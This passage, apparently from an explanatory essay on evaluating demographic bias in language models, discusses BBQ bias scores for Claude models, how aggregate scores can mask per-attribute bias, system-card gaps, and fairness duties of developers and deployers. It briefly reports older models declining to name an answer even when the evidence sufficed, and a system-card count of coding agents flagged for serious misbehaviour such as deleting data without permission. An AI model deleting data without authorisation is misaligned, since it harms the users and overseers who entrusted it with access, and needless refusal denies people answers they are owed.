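|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |

These scores show bias in either direction. On clear questions, Mythos 5.1 is slightly more likely to say the answer can't be determined if the right answer would confirm a stereotype than if it would contradict one. This is mild overcorrection, and a measure without a sign would not have shown it. Scoring clear and ambiguous questions separately is also good practice, because it shows that the older models often refused to name the right person even when the question gave enough evidence.

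But each score combines every attribute. BBQ has almost the same number of questions on race as on social class, about 6,900 each, so a lean towards stereotypes about race could cancel an equal lean away from stereotypes about class. Only 864 of the 58,492 questions concern sexual orientation, so if every question has equal weight, a 20-point drop in accuracy on those would lower the overall figure by only 0.3 points. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the same four columns for each attribute.

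OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a first-person fairness test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a more recent model, has long sections on harmful requests, attacks, health, factual errors and alignment, but none of these sections includes a test of demographic bias.

The same card does contain a good template for such a test, though OpenAI used it for another purpose. It gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work and counted flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. Astra had 34 flags and Sol had 73. The same design, with realistic applications instead of coding tasks, would show which groups gained and lost between two versions.

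*LLM Bias* sets requirements by level of risk. Systems that influence hiring, loans or medical triage start at the "high" level, which requires paired tests, tests covering people who belong to several groups, and continuous monitoring. Content about age raises the risk by one level, because age can produce the highest bias scores of any demographic category. This is useful given the evidence that training has shifted language models against older applicants. However, the guidance lets each organisation set its own thresholds and does not require a limit on how much any one group may lose.

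Even a much better system card could not cover every use of a general-purpose model. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for all those uses, but that it is possible to specify what developers and the organisations that deploy their models should each do. An employer knows which jobs it is filling and who applies, so it is better placed than the developer to run most of the tests described here. However, it depends on the developer to give notice before replacing a model and to keep the old version available, so that it can run both on the same applicants.
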